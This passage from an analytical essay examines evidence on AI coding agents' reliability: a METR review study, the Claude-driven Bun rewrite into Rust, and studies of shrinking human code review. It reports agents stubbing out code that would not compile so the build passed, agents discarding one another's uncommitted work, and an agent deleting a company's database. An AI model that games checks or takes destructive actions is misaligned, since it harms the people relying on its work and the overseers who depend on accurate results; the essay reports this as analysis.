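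Even a perfect set of tests would miss much of what makes a change acceptable. In a study by METR (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

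After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some of these patches failed to solve the problem, and others broke other code. Many were rejected only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which are not problems of false belief. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR warns that later models might do better. The models also had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. METR therefore doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do.

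The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are also small, and the human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. So neither a high score on the benchmark nor a lower one after stricter grading shows whether agents fail at serious programming.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

A much larger project provides a better test of the strong conclusion. Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, was written mostly in the programming language Zig until 2026. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the work took 11 days from first commit to merge and cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, and he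 used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so these figures come from an interested party.

At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors and, after that, the failing tests. Bun's existing tests were in TypeScript, so they worked for the Rust version too. The Linux test suite had 60,624 tests, with almost 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all platforms, and he checked that the tests were really running.

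Some of the errors were serious. Within the first two minutes of the full run, several agents sharing one copy of the repository ran Git commands that interfered with one another's work, including one that discards uncommitted changes. Later, when Sumner asked for all the components to compile, the agents replaced functions that had compiler errors with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions, and after a few hours the agents stopped doing this.

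Other errors got past the compiler, the reviewers and the tests. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. In one, the Zig code did necessary work inside a call to `assert`, which runs in every build. The agents translated this as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which the compiler removes from release builds together with everything inside it. The line looked the same in both languages, but losing that work broke the automatic reloading of web pages for some projects. In another case, an agent left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached.

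These regressions are strong evidence for the third premise, because few projects have a test suite this thorough. They also show the limits of automated review, since two copies of the model had read every line without catching them. A copy of the model that wrote the code may make the same mistake when reviewing it, and assume that similar-looking code behaves the same way in two languages.

These failures are much weaker evidence for the strong conclusion that they prevent reliable agentic programming. The port of Bun from Zig to Rust took 6,778 commits. If each commit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving a lasting error, and any lasting error meant failure, the chance of success would have been about 0.1%. The port did contain lasting errors, but the developers fixed all 19 known ones, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. Claude Code has run on the Rust version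 since June. Willison (2026) found supporting evidence in his own installation, which had a Bun version number newer than the latest official release.

The port was an unusually favourable case, though. The Zig code specified what almost every line of Rust should do, so the agents seldom had to guess the intended behaviour. Sumner had written the first version of Bun, spent about three hours preparing a translation guide with Claude, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* also stresses that the rewrite took much more than a simple prompt. Agents building a new product with vague requirements and no tests would have far fewer chances to discover a false belief.

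So the port refutes the claim that agents can't do any serious programming, but it doesn't show how much they can do. It is also consistent with the weak conclusion, because Sumner watched the agents for most of the 11 days and stepped in when the process went wrong.

Routine use supports the same conclusion. OpenAI reports that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. This figure is self-reported and measures how long agents ran, including any time spent on work that nobody kept. Outside researchers have also examined a company where models write most of the code.

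### Whether people can catch the rest

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the rise did not come simply from splitting work into smaller pieces.

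The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

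This supports the premise that people can't easily catch what the tests miss. Reading code takes time, and at this company the amount of code grew faster than the time available to read it. But the decline in human review was partly the company's choice. Late in the period, it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, and it might have kept more human review if it had valued it more.

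The best objection comes from the same data. After people at the company began reviewing less, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if reviewers had been catching many serious errors. After merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature.

He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out a slower one. Counts of reversals and quick fixes leave out errors that nobody has noticed, such as the weekly table in `tidetable` that is still in UTC. Developers may have put the AI label mostly on safer changes. The automated reviewers may also have caught the errors that people used to catch, in which case checking still mattered but people did less of it. A constant error rate also means more errors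 when there is more code. He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's reversals by 1.4, while total pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found less human review in a study of 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was about 50% in early 2024, before the study detected any AI use, so some of them evidently worked with little review before they had agents. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every kind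 of pull request, including those without signs of AI.

The weak conclusion also applies to human programmers. Before AI wrote most of its code, the company had people review 89% of changes, because humans make mistakes too. But a programmer can now produce twice as many changes, and the agent's account of a change may be the only one a reviewer reads.

Code review also doesn't cover everything an agent does. The request that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds and changed no code, so a reviewer would have had nothing to read before the database was gone. Supervising such actions requires limiting what the agent can do without approval.

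### What the people are still needed for

If agents were reliable enough to work alone, faster coding should lead to a similar increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They compared AI users with similar developers before and after adoption. Autocomplete tools increased commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the 180% increase in commits came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

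They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that the two mostly work as complements. In the standard textbook formula, with equal weights for AI effort *A* and human effort *H*, an elasticity of 0.25 gives an output of

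*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If human and AI effort both start at 1 and only AI effort rises, a 180% increase in it raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26%. The example assumes equal weights, but it illustrates how a scarce human contribution can limit output.

People at the bottleneck might be checking for false beliefs, but somebody also has to decide what to build, talk to users and take responsibility for a release. Some commits may be smaller than before, or belong to experiments that nobody meant to publish. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces but no rise in total usage, perhaps only because users have no more time for apps than before. Their results fit the weak conclusion, but would look much the same if agents never hallucinated and people were slow to decide what they wanted.

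OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring supervision. In a six-month period that ended in the summer of 2026, over half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An agent-based classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. In October, agents succeeded at 35% of tasks of this length. If fewer than half of those successes came without intervention, agents completed fewer than 18% of such tasks on their own. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures cover different months.

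The researcher may have intervened because the agent believed something false, such as a fact it had invented, but she may also have changed her mind, granted access to a machine or offered a hint the agent didn't need. OpenAI doesn't break the interventions down by reason, so it's unclear how many would disappear with better checks on the workspace.

Studies differ widely on how often people have to step in on agents' pull requests, partly because they count different things. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 15.4% of merged pull requests needed visible feedback or direct changes from a reviewer. Earlier work cited in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that people revised nearly half of Claude Code's merged pull requests before merging them. A newly hired programmer would probably also need some guidance on a task that takes most of a day. Rejections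 are just as hard to interpret. Of those examined in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1% had no visible reason.
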